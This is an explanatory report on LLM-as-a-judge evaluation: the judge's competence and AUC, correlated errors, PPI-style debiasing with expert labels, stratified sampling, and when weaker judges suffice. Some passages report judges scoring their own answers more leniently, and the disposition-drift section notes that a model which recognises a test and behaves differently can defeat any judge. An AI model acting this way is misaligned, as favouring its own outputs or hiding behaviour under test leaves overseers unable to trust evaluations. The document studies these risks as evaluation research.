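Some newer judges also favour their own answers. Compared with the average judge in *CyclicJudge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored its own answers on the MindEval benchmark 0.41 points higher and every other model's answers lower. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) reports no such leniency, on the grounds that each judge agreed least with experts on models from its own provider. This evidence is weak, because low agreement can come from leniency as easily as from strictness.

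### The judge as a solver

Chen and colleagues express the link between solving and judging as a formula that predicts a judge's AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance, and below 0.5 the judge tends to prefer wrong answers.

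Suppose each question has k possible answers and only one is right. The judge answers the question itself and is right with probability c, its competence. It then passes an output that matches its own answer and fails any other.

A correct output passes only if the judge is also right, so the true positive rate p is c. A wrong output passes only if the judge has made the same mistake. The judge is wrong with probability 1 − c, and if its mistakes are spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong answers, it gives any particular one with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). The true negative rate q is therefore 1 − (1 − c)/(k − 1).

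For pass-or-fail verdicts, the AUC is simply the average of p and q. The judge puts a correct answer above a wrong one with probability pq, and the two tie with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. Adding half of the ties to pq gives (p + q)/2. Substituting for p and q gives

AUC = 1/2 + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))

With four possible answers, the results are:

| Competence c | Correct outputs that pass | Wrong outputs that pass | AUC |
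| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 40% | 20% | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 10% | 0.80 |

A judge that guesses among four answers has a competence of 0.25 and can't tell right answers from wrong ones. With k possible answers, a judge is useful only if its competence c is above 1/k. If answers are free text, k is very large and two wrong answers rarely match, so the AUC approaches (1 + c)/2. A competence of 0.40 then gives an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.60 for four answers.

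The AUC also determines how much of the difference between two models appears in a judge's scores, if the judge has the same error rates on both. The measured difference is the true difference multiplied by p + q − 1, which equals 2 × AUC − 1. At an AUC of 0.60, a ten-point difference appears as two points.

In practice, models often fall for the same tempting wrong answer. Chen and colleagues use ρ (rho) for the probability that the judge's own answer matches a wrong output, so that

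AUC = (1 + c − ρ) / 2

If the judge with a competence of 0.40 spreads its mistakes evenly, ρ is 0.20. If ρ is 0.40 instead, the judge passes 40% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones. Its AUC is then 0.50, so its verdicts don't help separate correct outputs from wrong ones, even though its competence is well above the guessing rate.

The judge in Dorner and colleagues' reversed ranking is an extreme case. It passed 80 of one model's 85 correct answers and all 15 of its wrong ones, so it was right 80% of the time but had an AUC of 0.47.

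### How well the formula fits

Since shared mistakes and random noise both push the AUC down towards chance, Chen and colleagues treat the formula as an upper limit on the AUC rather than a prediction of it. They tested it on a system that repeatedly rewrites an AI agent's instructions and keeps the rewrites that improve the agent's results. The agent ran on Claude Haiku. Claude Sonnet and Haiku judged its answers, but the system used an answer key to decide which rewrites to keep.

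| Task | Judge | Competence | Ceiling on AUC | Observed AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research maths, 5 options | Sonnet | 27% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Factual questions, free text | Sonnet | 57% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Factual questions, free text | Haiku | 63% | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| GPQA-Diamond, 4 options | Sonnet | 63% | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond, 4 options | Haiku | 54% | 0.69 | 0.79 |

The result in the last row exceeds the ceiling. One likely reason is that the agent answered each GPQA question only once, so the AUC compared correct answers to some questions with wrong answers to others. A judge can do well on such comparisons by giving low scores to answers to hard questions, even if it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. This effect raised Sonnet's AUC on the factual questions from 0.74 to 0.86. Reading the agent's reasoning may also have helped Haiku solve the questions. A competence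 of 69% while judging, instead of 54%, would explain the result.

Four judges from other companies showed the same broad pattern. Their competence was 8% to 21% on the maths questions, with AUCs of 0.31 to 0.57, and 33% to 80% on the factual questions, with AUCs of 0.67 to 0.80. The factual AUCs for DeepSeek-8B and Qwen-7B are above the formula's ceiling by 0.08 and 0.11, but the researchers could not correct them for question difficulty.

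On GPQA-Diamond, three small judges answered 26% to 42% of the questions correctly, above the 25% guessing rate. They were still almost useless as judges, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. A judge should at least beat the guessing rate, but doing so doesn't show that it works.

In a small final experiment, the judge decided which rewrites to keep. On the maths questions, the agent's final accuracy was 24%, compared with 35% when rewrites were chosen at random. On the factual questions, a judge with an AUC of 0.74 never accepted a harmful rewrite, but rejected 44% of the good ones and did no better overall than random choice. Each result comes from only two or three runs.

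### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that a judge must solve a question to mark it. Chen and colleagues limit it to questions with a single right answer and no rubric or supplied evidence, because a judge can easily spot some errors, such as a wrong unit, in an answer it could not have produced.

It also assumes that the output doesn't affect the judge's own solution. GPT-4's mistake over the price of the books shows that this assumption can fail. A clear and correct solution could instead help the judge.

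The assumption that a judge compares the output with its own answer is more doubtful. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 11 judges on 21 tasks. At first sight, their results match those of Krumdick and colleagues. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 score (a measure of how accurately it picked out correct answers) of 91% on questions it could answer and 35% on the others.

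But the judges were lenient. On average, the share of answers they passed was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. Leniency does little harm on easy questions, where most answers are right, and judges can usually solve those questions too. When the researchers controlled for whether the answer was correct, the correlation between solving a question and marking an answer to it correctly fell below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never exceeded 0.5. They concluded that the ability to solve questions and the ability to mark answers are largely independent.

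This is a serious objection to choosing a judge by its competence alone. It matters less for Krumdick and colleagues' pairwise results, because every pair had one correct and one incorrect answer, and being lenient doesn't help a judge choose between them. Competence could still limit how well a judge can do, but many judges passed wrong answers to questions they had solved correctly, so they were not making full use of what they could work out.

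When Lin and colleagues gave each judge its own answer as a reference, the correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. On MMLU-Pro, this improved marking only for judges that could answer more than about half the questions.

### When the judge and the model make the same mistakes

The formula's remaining assumption is that wrong answers are spread evenly. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how far this is from the truth, using a similarity score that works like Cohen's kappa. The score is 0 if two models agree as often as their accuracy alone would predict, and positive if they agree more often, for example by choosing the same wrong option.

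The researchers gave 39 models questions from MMLU-Pro, once as multiple choice to measure accuracy and similarity, and once in free text. Nine judges then marked the free-text responses without seeing reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's responses as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

The preference went beyond a judge's own family. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accurate models tend to resemble each other and deserve high scores, which explains part of this. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. Using a judge from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee that its errors are independent of those of the model it scores.

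Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike, even across developers. This could undo some of the benefit of a more competent judge, because ρ may rise with c. However, they compared models of similar accuracy, so the trend is weaker evidence about an old judge marking a much stronger model. The models are also no longer current, and the results are correlations, so they don't prove that similarity caused the higher scores.

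Adding more judges may not help much either. Li and colleagues cite work by Rao and Callison-Burch in which three low-priced LLM judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. On each of 311 items in Li and colleagues' own data, at least 10 of 13 other judges were marked wrong, and JEV and GPT-6 Astra each got only 9.6% of these items right. Many of the labels on those items are questionable, so the judges may not have been wrong every time.

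More recent evidence comes from coding, where software tests provide the ground truth. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three judges mark code changes by 35 AI agents on 250 real software issues. The judges passed a larger share of the changes that failed the tests when a more capable agent had written them, even after Li allowed for differences between the issues. In a follow-up with eight other agent configurations on the same issues, the rank correlation between capability and this share was 0.94, and p + q − 1 fell as capability rose.

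A fixed judge may therefore become less reliable as the models it scores improve, perhaps because stronger agents make mistakes that are harder to see. In eight cases, the judges' scores indicated a clear improvement from one version of an agent to another, but the software tests could not establish one. The study is observational, and software tests sometimes pass bad code or fail good code.

### JudgeBench in 2024 and now

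Tan and colleagues released JudgeBench in 2024 to test whether judges can recognise a correct answer when they can't rely on style. Its questions cover knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. Judges of the time did poorly. Tan and colleagues reported a strong correlation between a model's ability to solve the questions and its ability to judge answers to them, but Lin and colleagues later disputed this correlation.

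Judges have since become much better at it. In tests by Li and colleagues, where guessing would score 50%, GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.0%, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored 88.9%, GPT-5.4 scored 90.9%, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 93.1%. Most of the newer models ran at a low reasoning setting, so they might score higher with more reasoning. JEV and GPT-6 Astra disagreed on 69 pairs, and a human reviewer sided with GPT-6 Astra on 57 of them and with JEV on one, so the cheap judge's lower score was not due to bad labels.

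However, GPT-4o wrote both answers in all 350 pairs, so a 2026 judge that scores 93% is marking answers from a 2024 model. That score doesn't measure how well the judge would mark answers from a model as strong as itself or stronger.

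## How far human labels can correct a weaker judge

If a judge scores a model's outputs six points too low on average, an evaluator who knows this can add the six points back. Experts can measure the error by scoring a small sample of the same outputs. Debiasing uses these expert scores, or labels, to correct a much larger set of judge scores. It works even with a poor judge, but a poor judge only slightly reduces the number of expert labels needed.

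### Subtracting the judge's average error

The standard debiasing method is prediction-powered inference (PPI). The name dates from 2023, but *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) traces the idea back to survey statistics in the 1970s. PPI takes four steps:

1. The judge scores a large number of the model's outputs.
2. Experts score a small random sample of them.
3. The evaluator compares the two sets of scores on that sample to estimate the judge bias.
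4. The evaluator subtracts the estimated bias from the judge's average on the other outputs.

As a formula, this is

estimate = J + (S − J′)

Here J is the judge's average score on the N outputs that only the judge has scored, S is the experts' average score on the n outputs they scored, and J′ is the judge's average score on those same n outputs.

Suppose a model's true score is 90% (b = 0.90), and a judge passes 90% of its correct outputs (p = 0.90) and fails 70% of its wrong ones (q = 0.70). On average, this judge passes 84% of outputs, so its bias is −6 points. Experts score 1,000 outputs and pass 90.4% of them. The judge passes 85.0% of the same 1,000 and 84.0% of the rest. The estimated bias is 85.0 − 90.4 = −5.4 points, so the corrected score is 84.0 + 5.4 = 89.4%.

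The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many random samples, whatever errors the judge makes. Any single estimate can still be off by chance. Its variance, which measures how much it would differ from one sample to another, is

Var(j)/N + Var(j − s)/n

where j and s are the judge's score and the expert's score for one output. Judge scores are cheap, so an evaluator can make N large and the first term tiny. The second term shrinks only if experts score more outputs.

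With expert labels alone, the variance would be Var(s)/n. PPI is therefore worse than ignoring the judge whenever the judge's errors vary more than the true scores do. This can easily happen with a strong model, because nearly all its outputs deserve the same score.

A version called PPI++ fixes this with a weight, λ (lambda):

estimate = S + λ(J − J′)

In the example, the judge passed 85% of the experts' sample and 84% of the other outputs, so the sample was probably a little easier than the rest. The experts' average should come down, and λ determines by how much. A λ of 1 gives plain PPI, and a λ of 0 ignores the judge. The best value here is about 0.4, which gives 90.4 − 0.4 × 1.0 = 90.0%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for pass-or-fail scores, PPI++ with the best λ reaches the lowest variance possible in large samples.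 For graded scores, a more flexible correction can do better.

### How many labels a judge saves

The sample efficiency factor is how many times larger the expert sample would have to be to match what the judge adds to it. A factor of 1 means that the judge adds nothing, and a factor of 2 means that it does as much as doubling the number of expert labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that for pass-or-fail scores, no unbiased method can have a factor above

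1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the ground-truth scores. The limit holds for any number of judge scores, as long as the experts score a random sample and the evaluator knows nothing else about the judge's errors. The proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates.

If m is the share of outputs that the judge passes, then

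ρ² = (p + q − 1)² × b(1 − b) / (m(1 − m))

For the judge in the example, this is 0.60² × 0.09 / (0.84 × 0.16), or about 0.24. The factor is 1 / 0.76, or about 1.3, so about 760 expert labels with the judge give the same precision as 1,000 without it. That is a modest reduction for a judge whose agreement rate is 88%. The table shows the standard error, the typical size of the chance error, when experts score 1,000 outputs and judge scores are unlimited.

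| Method | Standard error |
| --- | --- |
| Expert labels alone | 0.95 points |
| Plain PPI | 1.08 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.83 points |

Plain PPI makes the estimate worse. PPI++ narrows the 95% margin of error from about ±1.9 points to ±1.6, which is still too wide to separate models that are one point apart.

Agreement is a poor guide to the factor. A judge that passed a random 90% of this model's outputs would have no bias and agree with the experts 82% of the time, but its correlation with them would be zero, so it would save no labels. Dorner and colleagues show that such cases exist at every agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%. They suggest looking instead at (p + q)/2, which is the AUC of a pass-or-fail judge. For any judge that does better than chance, ρ² can't be larger than p + q − 1, so a judge with an AUC near 0.5 can save almost no labels.

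### Why a weaker judge can at most halve the work

The main theorem in the same paper shows that if a judge's agreement rate is at least 0.5 but no higher than the model's true score b, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the factor is at most 2. Dorner and colleagues use this condition to represent a judge that is no more capable than the model, on tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. When the judge marks yes-or-no questions by comparing answers with its own, its agreement rate equals its accuracy.

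The most helpful judge that the condition allows shows why. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, the judge's agreement rate can be at most 90%, so it must make at least 100 errors. It helps most if it fails all 100 wrong answers and makes its 100 errors by failing correct ones. Every answer it passes is then correct, but only half of the 200 it fails are wrong, so experts still have to check those 200.

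A coin toss has a variance of 0.25, and these verdicts make up 20% of the total, so the remaining variance is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. Without the judge, it would be 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. The factor is 0.09 / 0.05 = 1.8. As the model approaches a perfect score, the factor for this ideal judge approaches 2.

A judge that shares the model's mistakes helps far less. In the yes-or-no test that reversed the ranking, the factor can't exceed 1.125. For the judge that answered 80 of 100 questions correctly and the model that answered 85, the factor is only about 1.01, so experts would still have to score 991 outputs instead of 1,000.

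### What judges saved in experiments

Dorner and colleagues calculated the highest possible factor on three benchmarks, using models from 2024 or earlier. On MMLU, where the judge's own answers again served as the answer key, the factor was often well below 2 and exceeded 2 only when the leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it stayed below 2 even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

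A test on MT-Bench compared GPT-4's choices between two answers with the majority vote of experts, leaving out ties. The factor by which the judge reduced the expert labels needed came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. This fits the formula, which gives a factor of 1.96 (ρ² = 0.49) for a model that wins half its comparisons and a judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time in both directions. The theorem's condition isn't met in this example, because the judge's 85% agreement is well above the model's 50% score, but the judge still isn't accurate enough to save more labels.

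A judge that gives probabilities provides more information than one that only passes or fails answers. The researchers scored each model's answer by the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to it, which raised the factor for every model. The factor remained below 2 for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which were slightly weaker. It rose just above 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge. A version of the theorem also covers judges that give probabilities, but its limit applies only to PPI, not to every unbiased method.

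### Choosing which outputs the experts score

The theorem assumes that experts score a random sample of all the outputs. This assumption does not hold under stratified sampling, where the evaluator sorts the outputs into groups, called strata, and decides how many from each group the experts will score.

A judge that is weaker overall might still be stronger in some subjects, so Dorner and colleagues tested whether correcting the judge separately in each of MMLU's 57 subjects would help. When GPT-4 judged Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, both stronger models, the factor stayed below 2 in every subject. With the roles reversed, it exceeded 2 in six subjects when Claude was the judge and in one when Llama was.

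Another option is to group outputs by the judge's scores. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on four datasets that people had already labelled in full. They hid the human labels, revealed only those each method selected, and compared the resulting estimate with the true average. Their basic method sorts outputs into ten bins by judge score, samples each bin in proportion to its size, and averages the human labels. The estimate needs no debiasing because the judge's scores are used only to guide the sampling.

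On three datasets of human preferences, ordinary random sampling had a mean squared error (variance plus squared bias) 7% to 62% higher than this method. Adding the best possible linear correction for the judge's errors reduced the error by only another 1% to 3.5%. This sampling method and the correction use mostly the same information, so an evaluator can't add their gains. For pass-or-fail judges, the overlap is complete in large samples, where sampling passes and fails in proportion gives the same variance as PPI++.

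Larger gains are possible if experts score more outputs from the strata where their labels vary most. In the running example, about 96% of the outputs that the judge passes are correct, compared with only 56% of those it fails, so expert labels vary more among the failed outputs. Neyman allocation, the standard formula for dividing labels among strata, would send about a third of the expert labels to the 16% of outputs that the judge fails. This would raise the factor from 1.3 to 1.6, so about 615 labels would give the same precision as 1,000.

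But the evaluator needs to know where the judge is unreliable before collecting the human labels. Liu and colleagues tried to infer this from the judge's confidence on AttributedQA, a dataset of 19 question-answering systems that cite evidence for their answers. Compared with proportional sampling, this reduced the error for 13 systems, by as much as 49.5%, but increased it for the other six, by as much as 71.7%. In the worst case, the method cut the labels for one group of answers from 25 to five because the judge was almost certain about them, although people accepted only 77% of those answers.

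Several newer methods choose individual outputs for experts to score. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) describes one that uses an LLM's reported confidence to choose them. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) combines such selection with a PPI-style correction and reweights the labels to keep the estimate unbiased. A weak baseline can make these methods look better than they are. On AttributedQA, the active method RobustASI had lower error than its own random-sampling version for 18 of the 19 systems, but lower error than the simple ten-bin method for only four.

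A more precise score for each system doesn't always lead to better decisions. With 250 labels per system, the confidence-based allocation picked the best of the 19 systems in 97.2% of simulated evaluations, compared with 99.1% for proportional sampling. Liu and colleagues also tried using an initial batch of labels to decide how to allocate the rest. If they then simply averaged all the labels in each stratum, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 75% to 91% of the time. That would be a serious problem if a release depended on whether the whole interval was above a threshold.

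### Judges that make fewer mistakes than the model

The factor-of-two limit also depends on the judge being no better at judging than the model is at the task. If the judge makes ε (epsilon) times as many mistakes as the model, where ε is at most 1, Dorner and colleagues show that the limit rises to 2/ε. The limit is therefore 4 for a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model, and 20 for one that makes a tenth as many.

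These are again best cases. For the model with a true score of 90%, a judge with p and q both equal to 0.95 disagrees with the experts on 5% of outputs, half the model's error rate. The judge's factor is about 2.5, so about 395 labels would replace 1,000.

A weaker model can be this accurate if judging is much easier than answering. AttributedQA may be an example, because deciding whether the cited evidence supports an answer is easier than finding the answer and the evidence. The ten-bin method had less than half the error of random sampling for more than half of the 19 systems, a bigger gain than on any of the preference datasets. Expert reference answers can have a similar effect, as they did in the test with financial analysts, and an evaluator can reuse them for every new model.

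Another possibility is to train a specialised judge. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, estimated how often people prefer one model's answers to another's. Their method is essentially PPI++ and saves a share ρ² of the human labels. Off-the-shelf judges saved up to 12.2% of the labels. Judges fine-tuned on human preferences between other models' answers saved up to 24.8%, a factor of 1.33, which is still well short of 2. If the two models are equally good, a judge needs only about 75% agreement with the human labels to save 24.8%.

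Combining several judges could also help, but only if the panel's verdict is more accurate than any one judge's. Otherwise the theorem applies to the panel as it does to a single judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine LLM judges were so similar that the nine carried about as much information as two independent judges. The panel did no better than its best member. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the about 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent.

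### Assuming limits on the judge's error rates

PPI assumes nothing about the judge's error rates. If an evaluator knew p and q exactly, the judge's pass rate m would be enough to recover the true score:

b = (m − (1 − q)) / (p + q − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists developed in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the running example, it gives (0.84 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.90. There would be no limit on the savings, because each additional judge score would make m more precise. But if the evaluator believed that p was 0.95 when it was really 0.90, the formula would give 0.54 / 0.65, or about 83%. This is seven points too low, and more judge scores would not correct the error.

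Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise, constrained maximum likelihood, in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. The method looks for the values of b, p and q that best explain all the expert and judge scores, but restricts p and q to plausible ranges. It therefore no longer requires the estimate to be unbiased. The researchers use the same expert labels to set a range for each rate that should contain it with 75% probability.

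Their mathematical analysis covers the simpler case in which the evaluator fixes p and q at single values. If those values are right, the factor is 1 + (N/n)ρ². With 1,000 expert labels and 10,000 judge scores, that would be about 3.4 in the running example, compared with 1.3 for PPI++. If the values are slightly wrong, the variance stays low but the estimate is biased. The method can still be more accurate than an unbiased one when labels are scarce, because chance error then matters more than bias. More labels reduce chance error but not the bias, so the unbiased method eventually becomes more accurate. For a model that is usually right, the most damaging error is in the value for how often the judge marks correct outputs as wrong.

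With ranges instead of fixed values, the gains in real tests were much smaller. One test estimated how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe responses, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. Another estimated the error rate of a small Qwen model at classifying toxic comments, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Constrained maximum likelihood reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A stratified version, which grouped outputs by the judge's confidence, reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, roughly what 40% more expert labels would achieve. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. The judges in both tests were much larger than the models they judged, so the results don't show how well the method works with a weaker judge.

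Values of p and q measured once, on one model's outputs, can safely correct the scores of every later model only if p and q are the same for every model. Reusing them would save the most work, because later models would need no new expert labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this reuse on MMLU-Pro, using Mistral Large to judge Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

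| | Maths | Biology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the correction with error rates shared between the two models made the judge's mistake much worse, and its 95% interval, from −49 to −19 points, lay entirely on the wrong winner's side. The judge marked Gemma's answers much less accurately (p + q − 1 = 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38). The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by p + q − 1, so a small value magnifies any difference between the judge's error rates on the two models. PPI++ gave the right winner but overstated its lead by about ten points, and the PPI++ interval excluded the true value.

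In maths, the two values of p + q − 1 were 0.40 and 0.52, a difference that could have been due to chance. Sharing the error rates still turned a near tie into a clear win for Qwen. Fiedler recommends reporting p, q and p + q − 1 for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when p + q − 1 is low or differs between models. An evaluator needs expert labels for every model to check whether either is the case, so sharing saves fewer labels than intended.

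## When a less capable judge is good enough

Many evaluations don't need a judge that is at least as capable as the model it scores. The judge may only have to check an answer against a standard supplied by someone else, detect that a model has changed, rank models, or decide whether a critic's objection is right. Requiring every judge to be at least as capable would avoid the problems of weak judges, but it would leave the strongest model with no judge except itself, and some models favour their own answers.

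### Checking against a standard

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 1,022,117 takes some work, but checking the answer 1,009 × 1,013 takes one multiplication. When marking is this much easier than answering, a judge can make fewer mistakes in marking than the model makes in answering, even if the model is better at the task. The judge can then save more expert labels than the factor-of-two limit allows.

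Models tend to check solutions better than they solve problems, but the difference is easy to overstate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that models that solved 60% to 74% of the programming problems and logic puzzles in its tests judged proposed solutions correctly 76% to 91% of the time. The solutions came from the same models, so a checker that approved everything would have been right about 60% to 74% of the time.

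A rubric can make checking easier by supplying knowledge that the judge lacks. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), RAND researchers gave five LLM judges a scoring rubric and compared their grades with those of human experts on four kinds of material: school essays, responses to harmful requests, answers to specialised biology questions, and records of AI agents carrying out a biology task. The table shows the average size of the error, as a percentage of the scale, for three of the judges and for people without expertise in the subject, who graded two of the sets.

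| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini | Non-expert people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School essays | 13.4% | 12.8% | 12.9% | 15.9% |
| Harmful requests | 9.8% | 11.4% | 14.6% | – |
| Biology answers | 12.0% | 15.2% | 17.5% | 18.7% |
| Agent records | 3.8% | 4.1% | 10.5% | – |

On essays marked from one to six, an error of 13% is about two-thirds of a grade. GPT-4.1 mini came within two percentage points of the larger GPT-4.1 on everything except the biology answers. This supports the idea that a cheaper judge can be good enough once it has a rubric. It also fits the earlier finding that a cheap open model was no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 at grading mathematical proofs pass or fail.

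But a rubric doesn't make every judge accurate. In the study's main result, the better judges' error was 9 to 25 percentage points lower than that of weaker LLM judges with the same rubrics. On the harmful requests, Prometheus, an older open model trained specifically for grading, had an error of 34.6%. On the agent records, the very small GPT-4.1 nano had an error of 12.9%, more than three times that of GPT-4.1.

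The researchers estimate that GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much as the non-experts, or about a four-hundredth if they had earned typical crowd-work rates. The human comparison was a small pilot with three graders per subject. After the researchers adjusted for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's advantage was three points on the essays, and its advantage on the biology answers was not statistically significant.

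More elaborate rubrics mostly made the judges worse. When an LLM rewrote the rubric for the harmful requests in more detail, GPT-4.1's error rose from 9.8% to 43.6%. Breaking a task into small checks may still help weaker judges. When the judges checked the biology answers one required item at a time, Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%, while GPT-4.1's rose from 12.0% to 14.4%, though that rise could be due to chance.

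RAND did not design the study to test judges weaker than the models they score. Mistral 7B, a small model, wrote all the biology answers, and school pupils wrote the essays. A stronger model could give a correct answer that the rubric's writers had not thought of, or make a mistake that no criterion covers, and a judge that relies on the rubric would probably miss both. The average size of the error also doesn't indicate whether a judge is too lenient or too strict, so it can't be used to estimate how far off a model's total score would be.

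### Detecting change with a fixed judge

An evaluator can check whether an update has changed a model by scoring it with the same judge before and after. If the judge's true positive rate p and true negative rate q stay the same, the judged change is p + q − 1 times the true change, as with the gap between two models. With p at 0.90 and q at 0.70, a fall in the true score from 95% to 85% appears as a fall in the judged score from 87% to 81%. The judge understates the change but gets its direction right, and it doesn't need to be as capable as the model to do this.

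In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) uses this argument to defend weaker judges. Disposition drift is a change in how a model tends to behave, such as how readily it refuses dangerous requests, after a developer retrains or adjusts it. To create drift, Kaplan trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and answers, and varied the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice. The models then answered test questions on other subjects. One set asked, in various ways, whether the model would turn down resources or influence that its task didn't require. An LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled each reply as aligned or not.

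Before looking for drift, Kaplan ran a null test in which each of 40 model configurations answered every question twice and the judge scored both sets. The true difference was zero, so any measured difference was noise. On the questions about resources and influence, the two scores typically differed by about three percentage points. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, which is what chance would produce.

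Most of the noise came from the models being scored. When the judge scored 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label to 98.5% of them, and its inconsistency accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the comparisons. Kaplan concludes that an evaluator who wants more precision should add questions instead of switching to a better judge. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the method could reliably detect a change of about three points in the steadiest comparisons and about 6.5 to 11 points in the others.

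One of the main results shows a problem that a more capable judge would not have solved. When three-quarters of the training answers were harmful, Qwen's aligned replies fell by about 30 points with step-by-step reasoning switched off, but by only 1.2 points, within the noise, with it on. A second LLM judge, grading on a seven-point scale, also found no drift with reasoning on. The model had changed, but the change hardly appeared in the answers it gave after reasoning, so the evaluator needed to test both settings.

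The same study shows why a fixed judge is better at measuring changes than absolute rates. The judge looked for harmful advice in answers to medical questions that Kaplan had kept out of the training data. On answers already known to be harmful or safe, it caught only 77% of the harmful ones and labelled none of the safe ones harmful. With reasoning off, it labelled 54% of the answers from the fully harmful version of Qwen as harmful. If it missed the same share of harmful answers there, the true rate was about 70%. Either figure is clear evidence of a change from the version trained only on correct advice, which gave no answers that the judge labelled harmful.

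The argument's weak point is its assumption that p and q stay the same. The null test can't confirm this, because it compares two samples from one model, and a judge's error rates on those are bound to be equal. An update could make the model's mistakes harder to spot. This seems to have happened in Li's study of coding agents, where judges passed a larger share of faulty code when more capable agents had written it. A fixed judge is therefore safer for comparing two versions of one model after a small update than for comparing an old model with a much more capable one.

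Kaplan acknowledges two other limits. A judge can't detect a change that lies entirely within its blind spots or that none of the questions touch on. A model that recognises a test and behaves differently during it can defeat any judge, however capable. Two LLM judges rated how likely the questions were to come from a test, giving an average of six out of seven. The questions that looked most like a test didn't show less drift than the others, but Kaplan did not study models that hide drift deliberately. The judge that scored the two models was also much larger than either of them, so the experiment doesn't test a weaker judge.

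### Ranking newer models with older ones

A benchmark is saturated when leading models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer separate them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether older models could still tell newer ones apart by looking at how the newer ones solved the easy questions.

The researchers grouped models by half-year of release. For each group, they took questions that the three strongest models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly. One of those three older models served as the judge. It read two correct solutions to the same question, including the reasoning and any tool use, and picked the one that seemed to come from the more capable model. It saw each pair in both orders.

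To turn these choices into an estimate of capability, the researchers first calculated

ℓ = log((w + 1) / (n − w + 1))

where w is the number of times the judge preferred the new model to a particular older model, out of n verdicts. They then needed to know how much ℓ rises with a real difference in capability. They measured this sensitivity, k, by having the judge compare older models whose capabilities they already knew. If the older model has a capability of θᵣ, the estimate for the new model is

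θ = θᵣ + ℓ / k

As an invented example, suppose the judge prefers the new model in 60 of 80 verdicts, so ℓ is about 1.07. If k is 1.5, the new model is about 0.7 units more capable than the older one. The method averages such estimates over all the older models and benchmarks, giving more weight to benchmarks on which the judge's choices were more consistent.

The true capability of each new model was measured using harder questions that the judge never saw. The table shows the mean squared error for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. The baseline uses only the saturated scores, which can't distinguish the models, so it assigns every new model the average capability of the older ones.

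| | Baseline | Older model as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Maths | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

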